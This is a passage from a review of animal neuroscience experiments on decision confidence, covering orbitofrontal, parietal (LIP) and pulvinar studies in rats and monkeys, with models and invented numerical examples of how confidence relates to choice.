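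Lak and colleagues think that the areas that make perceptual decisions, rather than the OFC, probably compute confidence along with the choice. These areas would then relay the confidence to the OFC, which would combine it with other information about reward to predict the outcome of the choice. In support, they cite neurons that carry confidence signals outside the OFC, including in the parietal cortex and the pulvinar.

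If this view is right, the experiment separates the choice from a later use of confidence, not from the calculation of confidence. The researchers therefore conclude that confidence *reporting* and perceptual choice are at least partly distinct.

### Well-practised and new choices

In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) silenced the lateral OFC while rats chose between different amounts of two flavours of food pellet, shown by symbols on two screens. The rats chose as before, even though the same silencing disrupted their normal response when a food lost value.

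The researchers then considered whether they had silenced the wrong part of the OFC. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, repeated the experiment on the medial OFC in six rats. They measured the indifference point, the ratio of amounts at which a rat picks the two flavours equally often. It averaged 1.65 to 1 both with and without silencing, and the data were precise enough to detect a shift of about a tenth.

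They also checked that the silencing worked. In brain slices from three of the rats, the silencing light reduced neurons' firing. In the other rats, silencing made them give up sooner when each further pellet required more lever presses. These checks make the null result more convincing than the unchanged accuracy in the odour experiment, where the evidence that muscimol worked comes from the altered waits and the piriform injections.

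Other experiments contradict these findings. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silencing the lateral orbital area made mice choose erratically between juices. However, the mice identified the juices by smell, and the researchers could not rule out that silencing olfactory areas contributed to the effect. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that OFC activity during cue evaluation is important for rats' choices. The claim that practised choices can do without the OFC therefore holds only for some tasks.

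Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, tested two kinds of novelty to find conditions under which the area becomes necessary. When rats chose between familiar pairs of flavours in new combinations of amounts, such as three pellets against eight, silencing the lateral OFC had no detectable effect. Silencing did have an effect when rats chose between two flavours that they knew well but had never compared. Even normal rats had unstable preferences over roughly the first 44 trials, but rats with the lateral OFC silenced had more erratic preferences that did not fully settle during the session. After two more days of experience with the pair, silencing had no effect.

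This makes the odour experiment puzzling. Lak and colleagues' rats had trained for six to eight weeks, so waiting for water was as well practised as choosing between familiar pellets. The best strategy in the odour task was also the same every day. If rats need the OFC only while they are learning something new, muscimol should not have changed how long they waited. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* interprets the pellet experiments in roughly this way, concluding that OFC activity is crucial when an animal is updating its strategy.

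Lak and colleagues suggest instead that the OFC is needed when an animal must infer a value rather than use one stored from experience. The quality of the rat's odour reading changes on every trial, so it may have to work out its chance of reward afresh each time, even after long training. The pellet results complicate this proposal, because Gardner and colleagues argue that rats choosing among new amounts also rely on an internal model rather than stored habits, yet these rats did not need the OFC. They propose that the lateral OFC adds new information to an existing model, and they note a parallel between the erratic first choices and proposals that the area is involved in confidence.

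The two tasks also differ in what the rat can observe. It can see on the screens everything that distinguishes one pellet offer from another. In the odour task, it has to infer whether its choice was right, because nothing in the environment shows this.

*The orbitofrontal cortex updates beliefs for state inference* describes another experiment in which rats waited for water and had to infer whether they were in a period of high or low reward. They waited longer when they inferred that rewards were poor, since leaving then offered less. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed*, silencing the OFC abolished their ability to make this inference. Rats may therefore rely on the OFC to infer several hidden quantities, including confidence in an odour judgement, and not only to evaluate their own decisions.

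Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, found something similar in eight mice. The mice had to lick when scattered beeps gave way to a continuous tone. When the scattered beeps came more often, a few in a row were weaker evidence that the tone had started, and normal mice waited longer before licking. After muscimol injections into the OFC, the mice no longer adjusted their timing in this way.

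The effect was less selective than in the odour task, because the mice also responded less overall and more erratically. Marmur and colleagues could not tell whether the mice had lost track of how reliable the beeps were, could not use that knowledge, or could not keep to a stable policy. They add that muscimol can spread into neighbouring tissue and does not show which cells or connections matter.

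The odour experiment similarly doesn't show whether the rats lost their confidence estimate or lost the ability to apply it to waiting. Measuring how the rats change their choices on later trials would help to distinguish these possibilities, because confidence signals in the OFC also predict those changes. If silencing the OFC disturbed waiting but left the later changes intact, an estimate of confidence must have survived elsewhere in the brain.

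## Parietal neurons in monkeys that carry both choice and confidence

Lak and colleagues suspected that the brain areas that make a perceptual decision also compute confidence in it. In monkeys, the best-studied candidate is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose neurons track evidence for a choice that the animal reports with an eye movement. Recordings from LIP provide the strongest evidence against a separate process for confidence, because the same population of neurons carries information about both choice and confidence while the decision is still forming.

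### Firing that predicts opting out

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two monkeys on the opt-out version of the moving-dots task. The dots were shown for 100 to 900 milliseconds, and the share of dots moving together varied from trial to trial. The sure target, offered on half of the trials, appeared 500 to 750 milliseconds after the motion ended and gave about 80% as much juice as a correct choice. Because the monkeys could not know in advance whether they would get this option, they had good reason to decide on a direction every time.

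The monkeys were more accurate when they passed up the sure target than when it was not offered, at almost every motion strength and duration. The difference remained when the researchers replayed identical dot patterns, so it came at least partly from variation inside the monkeys, as the noise model of confidence requires.

The researchers recorded from 70 LIP neurons during the task. Each neuron fires when the monkey plans an eye movement to a particular part of the visual field, called its response field. The researchers placed one direction target inside the response field and the other on the opposite side of the screen. Firing rose before the monkey chose the target inside the field and fell before it chose the opposite one. When the monkey later took the sure target, firing was already at an intermediate level in the 200 milliseconds before that target appeared.

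An intermediate average firing rate on opt-out trials could come from a mixture of high and low rates. For example, a neuron that fired at 40 spikes per second on half of these trials and at 20 on the rest would average 30 without ever firing at that rate. The monkey would then have been in one of two definite states on every trial. Kiani and Shadlen found significantly less variation in firing across trials than such a mixture would produce.

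Another possibility is that weak motion causes both intermediate firing and opting out, without any direct link between them. To test this, the researchers subtracted each neuron's average response to each motion strength and direction. The remaining trial-to-trial fluctuations still predicted whether the monkey would take the sure target, even among trials with identical dot patterns.

Kiani and Shadlen also checked whether the monkeys treated the task as a choice among three targets, with some neurons building up a plan to look at the sure one. They recorded from another 19 neurons whose response fields contained the sure target's location. Before that target appeared, the activity of these neurons did not predict whether the monkey would choose it. The neurons that represented the two directions carried the information about confidence.

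### Evidence, time and the odds of being right

Kiani and Shadlen explain the choices and the opting out with a single running total of evidence, *v*. The total starts at zero. Apparent rightward motion adds to it, and apparent leftward motion subtracts from it. Noise makes the total wander, but on average it drifts towards the correct side, and faster when the motion is stronger. Accumulation stops when the total reaches an upper or lower bound, or when the dots disappear.

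The sign of *v* then gives the choice. The model computes confidence by converting *v* and the elapsed time, *t*, into the log odds that this choice is correct. If the log odds fall below a fixed criterion, the monkey takes the sure target when it is available.

Time matters because the monkey does not know how strong the motion is. Suppose that noise adds a variance of 1 per second and that several motion strengths are equally common, each with its own drift rate μ. If *v* is positive, so that the monkey chooses right, Bayes' rule gives:

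log odds of being correct = log [ Σ e^(μv − μ²t/2) / Σ e^(−μv − μ²t/2) ]

Both sums run over the possible strengths. With only one strength, the time terms would cancel and the log odds would be 2μ*v*, so confidence would depend only on the amount of evidence. With a mixture of strengths, the same amount of evidence implies a lower probability of being correct if it took longer to arrive. The table shows this probability in an invented example with two strengths, whose drift rates are 0.5 and 3 units per second.

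| Total evidence for the chosen direction | Reached after 0.2 s | Reached after 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

After 0.8 seconds of strong motion, the total would average 2.4. A total of only 1 therefore suggests weak motion, which leads to more errors. A monkey maximizing its juice on each trial would take a sure reward worth 80% of the large one whenever its chance of being right was below 0.8. It would choose a direction if the total reached 1 after 0.2 seconds, but opt out if that took 0.8 seconds.

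Kiani and Shadlen fitted the model's three parameters to the frequency of sure-target choices and the accuracy on trials without a sure target. Without further adjustment, they then predicted how accurate the monkeys would be when they passed up the sure target, and the prediction accounted for 95% of the variation in the data. This is better evidence for confidence than the accuracy difference alone, since a monkey that opted out only when its attention had wandered would not necessarily have improved by the predicted amount. The model can also accommodate some lapses of attention, because if a lapse leaves little accumulated evidence, the total stays near zero and confidence is rightly low.

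In this account, confidence requires only a rule that maps accumulated evidence and elapsed time onto the odds of success, with no separate evidence or accumulation process. Kiani and Shadlen suggest that a monkey could learn this rule by association, from how often each pattern of LIP firing had led to juice, and they argue that this makes a metacognitive explanation of opting out unnecessary. They add that an animal aware of its own uncertainty might base that awareness on the same signals. They also think it likely that LIP passes the result to areas that anticipate reward, which would fit the confidence signals in the rat orbitofrontal cortex.

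### Choosing and betting with one eye movement

In the opt-out task, no single trial yields both a direction and a report of low confidence. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2025), in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, avoided this by having two monkeys report a choice and a bet together. Each monkey watched moving dots and, when ready, looked at one of four targets. Two targets meant "left" and two meant "right", with a high bet and a low bet for each direction. A correct high bet earned more juice than a correct low bet, but a wrong high bet delayed the next trial by two to three seconds. A wrong low bet carried no penalty.

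*Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, a preprint of the study, reports 202,689 trials and recordings from 407 LIP neurons. The monkeys discriminated the motion better when they bet high, even when the dots were identical. They still performed well on low-bet trials, so they were not betting low to avoid the decision. They tended to bet high less often when they took longer to respond, as the accumulation model predicts for most motion strengths.

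The researchers wanted to know whether the brain computes confidence along with the choice or only afterwards. In the serial model they tested, a first round of accumulation determines the choice and a second determines the bet. In the parallel model, two accumulators, one for each direction, race to a bound. The winner determines the choice and the response time. Confidence depends on how far behind the loser is and how long the race took.

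The parallel model fitted both monkeys better. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, it scored 824,000 and 1,210,000, compared with 879,000 and 1,300,000 for the serial model (lower is better). Motion on the screen also influenced the choice and the bet during largely the same periods. If the monkeys had always decided on the direction first, early motion should have affected mainly the choice and late motion mainly the bet.

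Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch emphasize the errors. The monkeys bet high more often as the motion got stronger, even when they chose the wrong direction. The serial model predicts the opposite, because a second look at strong motion tends to reveal the mistake. However, this result may be weaker evidence about timing than it seems. Confidence on errors also rose when Xue, Fung and Rahnev made a stimulus clearer, perhaps because people could tell that it was clear. A serial process that used this information might produce the same rise. The fits and the timing of the motion's influence are therefore better evidence for parallel processing than the errors are.

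The researchers trained one decoder to predict the monkey's choice from the firing of the neurons recorded in a session, and another to predict its bet. Both began to perform better than chance about 200 milliseconds after the motion started. During the decision, the strength of the choice signal predicted the decoded bet best when both were measured at the same moment. Even when the dots had no overall direction, the choice signal was stronger on trials that the second decoder classified as high bets.

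The two decoders used overlapping but far from identical sets of neurons. The correlation between a neuron's importance for the choice and its importance for the bet was 0.18 in one monkey and 0.21 in the other. The neurons' contributions varied continuously, and the researchers found no sign of two distinct groups for the choice and the bet.

The main limitation is that each bet required a particular eye movement, because the high and low targets stayed in the same places throughout a session. A neuron that represents a plan to look at the upper left target would carry information about both the direction and the bet, even if another area had computed the confidence. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch reply that the firing had the statistical properties of noisy accumulation, such as variance that grew steadily over time, which a simple movement plan would not easily explain. But a plan that another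 area continuously updated with accumulated evidence might have the same properties. The experiment is stronger evidence that choice and confidence develop together in LIP than that LIP computes either of them.

### Reading accuracy from a population

One way to avoid the problem of movement plans is to look for confidence in monkeys that never have to report it. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Ariel Zylberberg and Michael Shadlen reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that only chose a direction. Dense electrodes had recorded 54 to 203 neurons at once in each of eight sessions. The researchers tried to use the firing of neurons whose response fields contained one of the targets to predict whether the monkey's choice would be correct. They counted spikes between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the eye movement, while the monkey was still looking straight ahead.

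When monkeys chose the target in the response field, the decoder's predictions separated correct choices from errors with an AUROC of 0.72. The calculation is the same as for the type-2 AUROC, with the decoder's output in place of the animal's confidence behaviour. The score pools all motion strengths, so part of it probably reflects how easy each trial was. The monkeys' gaze positions gave a score of only 0.57, so small differences in eye movements are unlikely to explain the result.

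The result was unexpected because the average firing of these neurons reaches about the same level before every such choice, whether the decision was easy or hard. The information was in the differences between neurons. Some fired more when the motion was strong, and others fired more when the decision had taken a long time. A third group reached roughly the same level regardless of motion strength or decision time, and best predicted which target the monkey would choose. The neurons' properties varied continuously, so the division into groups was a convenience.

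An invented example shows how one population can carry both choice and confidence. Suppose the neurons that follow motion strength average 12 spikes on one trial and 8 on another, while those that follow elapsed time average 8 and then 12. Adding the two averages gives 20 on both trials, so the choice signal is the same. Subtracting the second group's average from the first's gives 4 on the first trial and −4 on the second, indicating that the choice on the first trial is more likely to be correct.

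Zylberberg and Shadlen found that the best weights for predicting the choice and the best weights for predicting its accuracy had a cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means proportional and 0 means unrelated. The choice weights distinguished left from right choices with an AUROC of 0.96, but correct choices from errors with an AUROC of only 0.57. Choice and confidence can therefore share neurons but require different readouts, so an intervention might disrupt only one of them.

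Information about the choice appeared 165 milliseconds after the motion began and information about accuracy after 187 milliseconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. This agrees with the parallel timing in the betting experiment, but the two studies differ on where the confidence information comes from. In the parallel model that Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch favour, it comes from the losing accumulator, because the winner always finishes at the same bound. Zylberberg and Shadlen found more information about accuracy when the recorded neurons represented the winner rather than the loser. Models that reduce each accumulator to a single number may leave out information that the individual neurons retain.

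The monkeys never reported their confidence, so the experiment cannot show that they used this information. Zylberberg and Shadlen argue that it would be easy to use because a weighted sum is enough to extract it. They also found that the decoded signal varied with motion strength, response time and accuracy much as people's confidence does in a similar task. But the signal might represent expected reward, since the amount of juice for a correct choice did not vary independently of the chance of being correct.

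### Changing the evidence for choice and confidence

If choice and confidence come from the same evidence, artificially changing that evidence should affect both by matching amounts. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014) by passing weak electrical currents through two neighbouring visual areas, the middle temporal (MT) and medial superior temporal areas. Neurons that prefer the same direction of motion cluster together there, so a weak current can strengthen the signal for one direction. They stimulated 63 sites in two monkeys, on a random half of trials. The monkeys could sometimes opt out.

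Suppose the current activates neurons that prefer rightward motion and has the same effect as 11% more dots moving right. The monkey should now be least certain when 11% of the dots move left, because the two influences cancel. It should be more confident than usual about rightward motion and less confident about weak leftward motion. The researchers estimated this average effect of 11% from the sure-target choices.

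The monkeys behaved this way. Stimulation shifted both the choices and the pattern of opting out, and the sizes of the two shifts correlated closely across sites (r = 0.87). The monkeys did not opt out more often overall, as they might have if the artificial activity had simply confused them. Fetsch and colleagues then used the model, with the effect they had estimated from opting out, to predict the monkeys' directional choices. The predictions closely matched the data, although the researchers had assumed that stimulation did not change the rule for converting evidence into confidence.

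At eight sites, they also used a current ten times as strong, which spread to neurons with different preferred directions. This made the monkeys worse at judging the motion and raised the share of sure-target choices from 45% to 49%. The monkeys could therefore express lower confidence when stimulation made the evidence worse.

The weak current slightly reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion, yet they also opted out slightly less often when the motion was ambiguous, so their accuracy fell while their confidence rose. Fetsch and colleagues explain both effects with added noise, which pushes the running total away from zero in either direction. If the monkey goes on converting totals into confidence as before, it treats these larger totals as stronger evidence, even though they are less reliable. Confidence and accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions within a single process,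 so a dissociation of this kind is not enough to show that two processes are at work.

The complementary experiment, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons in two monkeys. When the light reduced local firing by more than about 45%, it shifted choices away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1% of the dots, and shifted confidence the same way by 2.9%. Both effects were larger on trials with brief motion, at 4.7% and 5.7% among the first 500 trials of a session. Neither was detectable when the motion lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds.

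The effects also faded over tens of minutes, although the light continued to suppress the neurons. The effect on confidence appeared to fade sooner than the effect on choice and to reverse for a while. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers note that choice and confidence might be partly separable even in how the brain uses sensory evidence.

These experiments show that MT supplies evidence for both choice and confidence. They provide weaker support for the claim that a single mechanism downstream of MT handles both. Changing the evidence from MT would also shift both if one circuit used it to choose and another used it to estimate confidence. A separate confidence circuit is still possible, but to explain the close quantitative match, it would have to apply the same relationship between evidence and accuracy with and without stimulation.

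### Silencing LIP

A more direct test is to silence LIP. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from LIP and MT in two monkeys and then injected muscimol into one area or the other. They first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. This measure, called choice probability, is 0.5 when there is no relationship. It averaged 0.70 in LIP but only 0.54 in MT, so LIP appeared much more closely involved in the decision.

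Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion far more than silencing LIP did, the opposite of what one might expect from these numbers. Muscimol in MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5% over six sessions. In LIP, it reduced sensitivity by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Recordings beside the injection site showed that the LIP neurons had stopped firing. The LIP injections also made the monkeys less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the injection in a simpler task, where they could look at either of two remembered targets.

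Katz and colleagues conclude that LIP's decision signals do not appear critical for computing the choice and may reflect feedback or extensive training. They acknowledge that LIP might contribute alongside other areas that can support the choice without it. They looked for signs that the monkeys were compensating for the loss of LIP activity, within and across sessions, and found none.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find such signs. They first mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. They used muscimol in three monkeys and a drug acting on engineered receptors in a fourth. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared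 first.

During the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced area. The bias usually faded gradually and had nearly disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The neurons remained silent throughout, so other parts of the brain, or untouched parts of LIP, must have made up for the loss.

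Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would have made the initial effect smaller and the compensation faster. They also note that differences in the moving stimulus may have made accumulation over time less important in the earlier experiment. Their result shows that LIP can influence choices, but not that it is the only place where evidence accumulates. In their experiment, silencing LIP mainly biased choices towards one side, and its effects on sensitivity were inconsistent across monkeys.

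Other areas may determine when the decision ends. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus prolonged the build-up of activity in LIP and raised firing just before the choice by 28%. This suggests that the threshold for committing to a choice lies in circuits downstream of LIP.

Neither Katz and colleagues nor Jeurissen and colleagues let their monkeys opt out or bet, so their experiments did not test whether confidence depends on LIP. The LIP firing that Kiani and Shadlen recorded predicts opting out, but the monkey may base its confidence on a similar signal in another area, as it apparently can for its choice when LIP is silenced. Shared coding in LIP therefore shows that one population can carry both choice and confidence, but not which population the animal uses.

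Compensation also makes the rat experiments harder to interpret. The unchanged accuracy of Lak and colleagues' rats could mean that the orbitofrontal cortex plays no part in odour choices, or that other areas took over the choice but could not take over the confidence-based waiting. Lak and colleagues began testing about half an hour after the injection and compared whole sessions, so they could have missed a brief effect on the choices.

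## Silencing the pulvinar in monkeys

Komura, Nikkuni and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, silenced the pulvinar in monkeys, a visual nucleus of the thalamus (a relay structure beneath the cortex). Unlike in the LIP inactivation studies, the monkeys could opt out. After the silencing, they opted out more often but categorised what they saw as well as before. This resembles the result in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, but it is weaker evidence for a loss of metacognition.

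### Neurons that follow certainty but not category

Komura and colleagues recorded from single pulvinar neurons while monkeys categorised visual motion that varied in ambiguity. In one version of the task the monkeys could only give a category, while in the other they could also opt out by choosing an "escape" option.

Most pulvinar responses did not correlate with the category the monkey perceived. They varied with the ambiguity of the stimulus and were weaker on trials where the monkey escaped. The firing rate of a single pulvinar neuron is therefore informative about confidence by itself, whereas reading confidence from LIP requires comparing neurons that favour different directions.

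Komura and colleagues supported this interpretation with a model of categorisation and confidence, and concluded that pulvinar activity encodes how certain the monkey is of its categorisation. In the noise model used for the rats, a neuron that does this would track how far the internal reading is from the boundary, but not which side it falls on.

*Engagement of Pulvino-cortical Feedforward and Feedback Pathways in Cognitive Computations* (Jaramillo, Mejias and Wang, 2019) shows how a circuit could produce this signal. In the simulation, two cortical populations, one for each direction of motion, compete. Both excite a pulvinar neuron directly and inhibit it indirectly, through a neighbouring part of the thalamus. When a population fires faster, its excitatory connection strengthens and its inhibitory one weakens, so on balance the winning population excites the pulvinar neuron and the losing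 population inhibits it. As a result, the pulvinar neuron follows the size of the difference between the two rates. Cortical rates of 30 and 10 spikes per second would give a difference of 20 whichever direction was winning, and rates of 21 and 19 would give 2.

The simulated monkey escapes if the firing rates of the two cortical populations differ by less than 4 spikes per second when it has to decide. Removing the pulvinar's feedback to the cortex on one side made it escape more often, as in the real experiment. Because the escape rule depends on the cortical rates and not on the pulvinar's summary of them, the extra escapes come from a change in the competition between the cortical populations. When the simulated monkey could answer in its own time, the same lesion made its decisions slower and more accurate, especially for weak motion. A nucleus can thus carry a confidence signal and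 affect opting out when silenced, even if the animal never uses that signal.

A lapse of attention to the stimulus might also explain the recordings, because pulvinar neurons respond to cues that direct attention. Such a lapse could both weaken their firing and lead the monkey to escape. The thesis *Multiplexed representations of uncertainty by mouse pulvinar-prefrontal projections during goal-directed behaviors* concludes that the corresponding nucleus in mice contributes to attention and decisions by signalling ongoing uncertainty, combined with the animal's recent behaviour.

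### More escapes with the same accuracy

Silencing the pulvinar on one side of the brain increased escapes without affecting categorisation. Escapes increased only when the target was on the opposite side, where an effect should appear because each half of the brain deals mainly with the opposite half of the visual field.

An increase in escapes could reflect a change in confidence bias or a loss of metacognitive sensitivity. The table gives an invented example with ten trials. On six of them, the monkey's answer is correct, or would be if it didn't escape. The monkey has an internal confidence signal on each trial, measured in arbitrary units, and normally escapes if the signal is below 20.

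| Invented case | Signal when correct | Signal when wrong | Escapes | Accuracy when it answers | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal monkey | 45, 41, 37, 31, 27, 18 | 35, 29, 23, 14 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Every signal 10 units lower | 35, 31, 27, 21, 17, 8 | 25, 19, 13, 4 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 |
| Normal signal, but escapes below 30 | 45, 41, 37, 31, 27, 18 | 35, 29, 23, 14 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 |
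| Lower signals, reshuffled | 35, 27, 21, 19, 13, 4 | 31, 25, 17, 8 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

Escapes rise from two to five in all three altered cases, and the monkey would still get six of ten right if it had to answer every time. Only the monkey with reshuffled signals has lost metacognitive sensitivity. Lowering every signal makes the monkey less confident, but its confidence separates correct trials from errors as well as before. Raising the cut-off to 30 leaves its confidence unchanged and changes only how confident it must be to answer. The two main behavioural findings of Komura and colleagues, more escapes and steady categorisation, fit all three cases.

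Opt-out behaviour does not yield a type-2 AUROC, but accuracy on the trials that the monkey accepts gives some indirect information. If the monkey would be right on a share *A* of all trials, escapes on a share *e*, and is right on a share *B* of those it accepts, then its accuracy on the declined trials would have been:

Accuracy on declined trials = [A − (1 − e)B] / e

If the signals are lowered or the cut-off is raised, this gives (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5, or 40%, so the monkey is still declining the trials on which it would do worse. If the signals are reshuffled, it gives 60%, the same as on the trials the monkey accepts. The calculation could therefore reveal a complete loss of sensitivity, assuming the monkey categorises equally well whether or not it can escape. It cannot distinguish lower confidence from a higher cut-off, because both produce the same behaviour.

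The expected effect on escapes also depends on how the drug changes the signal. If the monkeys based their escapes directly on pulvinar firing and the drug silenced every relevant neuron on one side, all stimuli on the affected side would produce the lowest possible signal. The monkeys should then lose sensitivity, escaping from easy stimuli as readily as from hard ones. If the drug only weakened the signal by a constant amount, escapes would increase but still depend on difficulty.

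In the rats, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex left the average wait unchanged but made wait times less predictive of accuracy. Silencing the pulvinar in monkeys produced nearly the opposite pattern, changing their overall tendency to accept or decline. On this evidence, it is safer to describe the effect as a change in confidence bias, or in behaviour that looks like confidence bias.

### Risk, attention and the affected side

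Lak and colleagues cite Kepecs's commentary *The uncertainty of it all* (2013) for two other explanations of the extra escapes. Silencing the pulvinar might have made the monkeys less willing to take risks, or less attentive.

A monkey that dislikes risk will escape more often at the same level of confidence. Suppose the certain reward is 65% as large as the reward for a correct answer. A monkey that values juice in proportion to its amount should escape when its confidence is below 0.65. If it values juice by the square root of the amount, a simple way to model risk aversion, the cut-off rises to √0.65, or about 0.81. It would then escape on many trials that it previously accepted, as in the invented case with the higher cut-off.

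The one-sided effect is evidence against the monkeys having become more cautious, less thirsty or drowsy, since any of these should have increased escapes wherever the target appeared. But the monkeys may still have placed less value on acting on stimuli on one side. *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making* (2013) reports that monkeys with one pulvinar silenced preferred targets on the unaffected side when both sides offered the same reward, and that a large reward on the affected side reduced this preference. It concludes that the dorsal pulvinar helps determine how desirable a movement goal is. If targets on only one side became less desirable, a monkey could escape more often there without any change in its estimate of how likely it was to be right.

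Reduced attention fits the one-sided effect even better. *Pulvinar inactivation disrupts selection of movement plans* (2010) found that silencing the dorsal pulvinar on one side of the brain caused spatial neglect, a tendency to disregard one side of space. The main evidence against the attention account is that categorisation did not get worse, though it should have if the monkeys had missed part of the stimulus.

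That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a small loss of accuracy can accompany a larger rise in escapes. The inattentive monkey in the earlier example attended on 80% of trials and scored 82%. If it attended on only 70% of trials, its accuracy would fall by 4 percentage points, to 78%. But if it escaped whenever its attention wandered, its escapes would rise by 10 points, from 20% to 30%.

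An attention deficit may also appear only when stimuli compete. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (Kaduk, Wilke and Kagan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Desimone and colleagues silenced the lateral pulvinar in one monkey. The monkey made more errors when the target was on the affected side and a distractor was on the other. Silencing had no significant effect when both were on the same side. Komura and colleagues presented no competing distractor on the opposite side, so their monkeys might have categorised normally despite a similar deficit.

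### A spatial bias without a perceptual deficit

Kaduk and colleagues silenced the dorsal pulvinar, a region that includes the medial nucleus where Komura and colleagues found confidence signals. They tested whether this impairs perception or biases which side the monkeys choose. Two monkeys had to look at a red dot when one appeared, and to keep looking at the centre when there were only distractors. The distractors were yellow, which made the task easy, or orange, which made it hard. Sometimes a single dot appeared on the left or right, and sometimes there was one on each side.

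The researchers measured how often each monkey looked at a red dot on a given side (the hit rate, *H*) and how often it wrongly looked at a distractor there (the false-alarm rate, *F*). Signal detection theory turns these rates into two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. *d′* measures how well the monkey tells targets from distractors, and the criterion measures its reluctance to look at that side. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a *d′* of 2 and a criterion of 0. If these rates fall to 69% and 7%, *d′* is still 2 but the criterion rises to 0.5, so only the monkey's bias has changed. If hits fall to 69% but false alarms rise to 31%, *d′* drops to 1 and the criterion remains 0, so only its perception has worsened.

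Each monkey completed seven sessions with a silencing drug in the pulvinar on one side and seven control sessions. After the injections, both monkeys were slower to look at targets on the affected side. When the dots on both sides were identical, they chose red dots less often on the affected side and more often on the other side. Their criterion shifted away from the affected side, but *d′* there did not change significantly in the hard version of the task.

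The researchers chose each monkey's dose in pilot sessions partly because it produced a preference between two red dots, so that preference is not independent evidence. The responses to distractors are more informative. A monkey that confused the colours on the affected side should have looked at distractors there more often, and neither monkey did.

In the easy version with identical dots, *d′* on the affected side did fall in both monkeys. They already looked at yellow dots so rarely that their false alarms could not fall along with their hits, so a bias alone would lower the measured *d′*. The second monkey also became less accurate when a target and a distractor appeared on opposite sides, and its *d′* fell on both sides. Kaduk and colleagues suggest that it had been comparing the two dots directly and that its bias interfered with the comparison. This is plausible, but they proposed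 it after seeing the data, so that monkey's perception may not have been entirely normal.

In the trials with a single dot, which are closest to the experiment of Komura and colleagues, the monkeys again looked less often at the affected side, although the shift in criterion was significant in only one of them. In earlier studies from the same group, where the monkeys always had to look at the single target, silencing did not reduce correct selections. Kaduk and colleagues think the option of staying at the centre created enough competition to reveal the bias.

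The opt-out experiment follows the same pattern. Silencing had no effect when the monkeys had to categorise the target, but it made them less willing to do so when they could escape instead. Both sets of results could have the same cause if silencing weakens the tendency to act on any stimulus on the affected side. In the motion task, both categories apply to the same stimulus, so the choice between them would stay the same and only escaping would become more attractive. In the colour task, the stimulus competes with the centre or with another dot, so the choice itself would shift.

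The monkeys in the colour task looked at the dot they chose, whereas those of Komura and colleagues used manual responses that did not depend on where the stimulus was. A reluctance to move the eyes to one side could therefore explain the colour results but not the escapes. A shared cause would have to be broader, such as the stimulus attracting less attention.

Kaduk and colleagues did not ask their monkeys for confidence judgements, and they accept that lower confidence about stimuli on one side might make a monkey avoid that side, or that a bias against the side might lower the monkey's confidence. Their study therefore does not refute the confidence account, but it does show that silencing this region can shift choices away from one side while leaving perception largely intact. Finding more escapes and normal categorisation is therefore no longer good evidence that the pulvinar has a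 specific role in confidence.

Post-decision wagering would be more informative because it would show whether silencing the pulvinar made bets on the affected side smaller or less predictive of accuracy.

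## Disrupting the prefrontal cortex in monkeys that judge their own performance

The monkeys in the pulvinar experiment could decline to make a choice but could not bet on one they had made. Other researchers have used bets placed after a decision to study the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobe) and neighbouring frontal areas. Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012), in *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*, recorded from single neurons in these areas while two monkeys made a choice and then bet on whether it was right.

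### Neurons that link a choice to a bet

A target appeared at one of four places on a screen, and masks covered all four places 17 to 67 milliseconds later. The monkey looked at the place where it thought the target had been. Without getting any feedback, it then looked at one of two new targets to bet high or low. According to *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, a high bet brought the largest reward after a correct choice but no reward and a five-second timeout after an error, while a low bet always brought a small reward.

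The researchers measured how well the bets matched the choices with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

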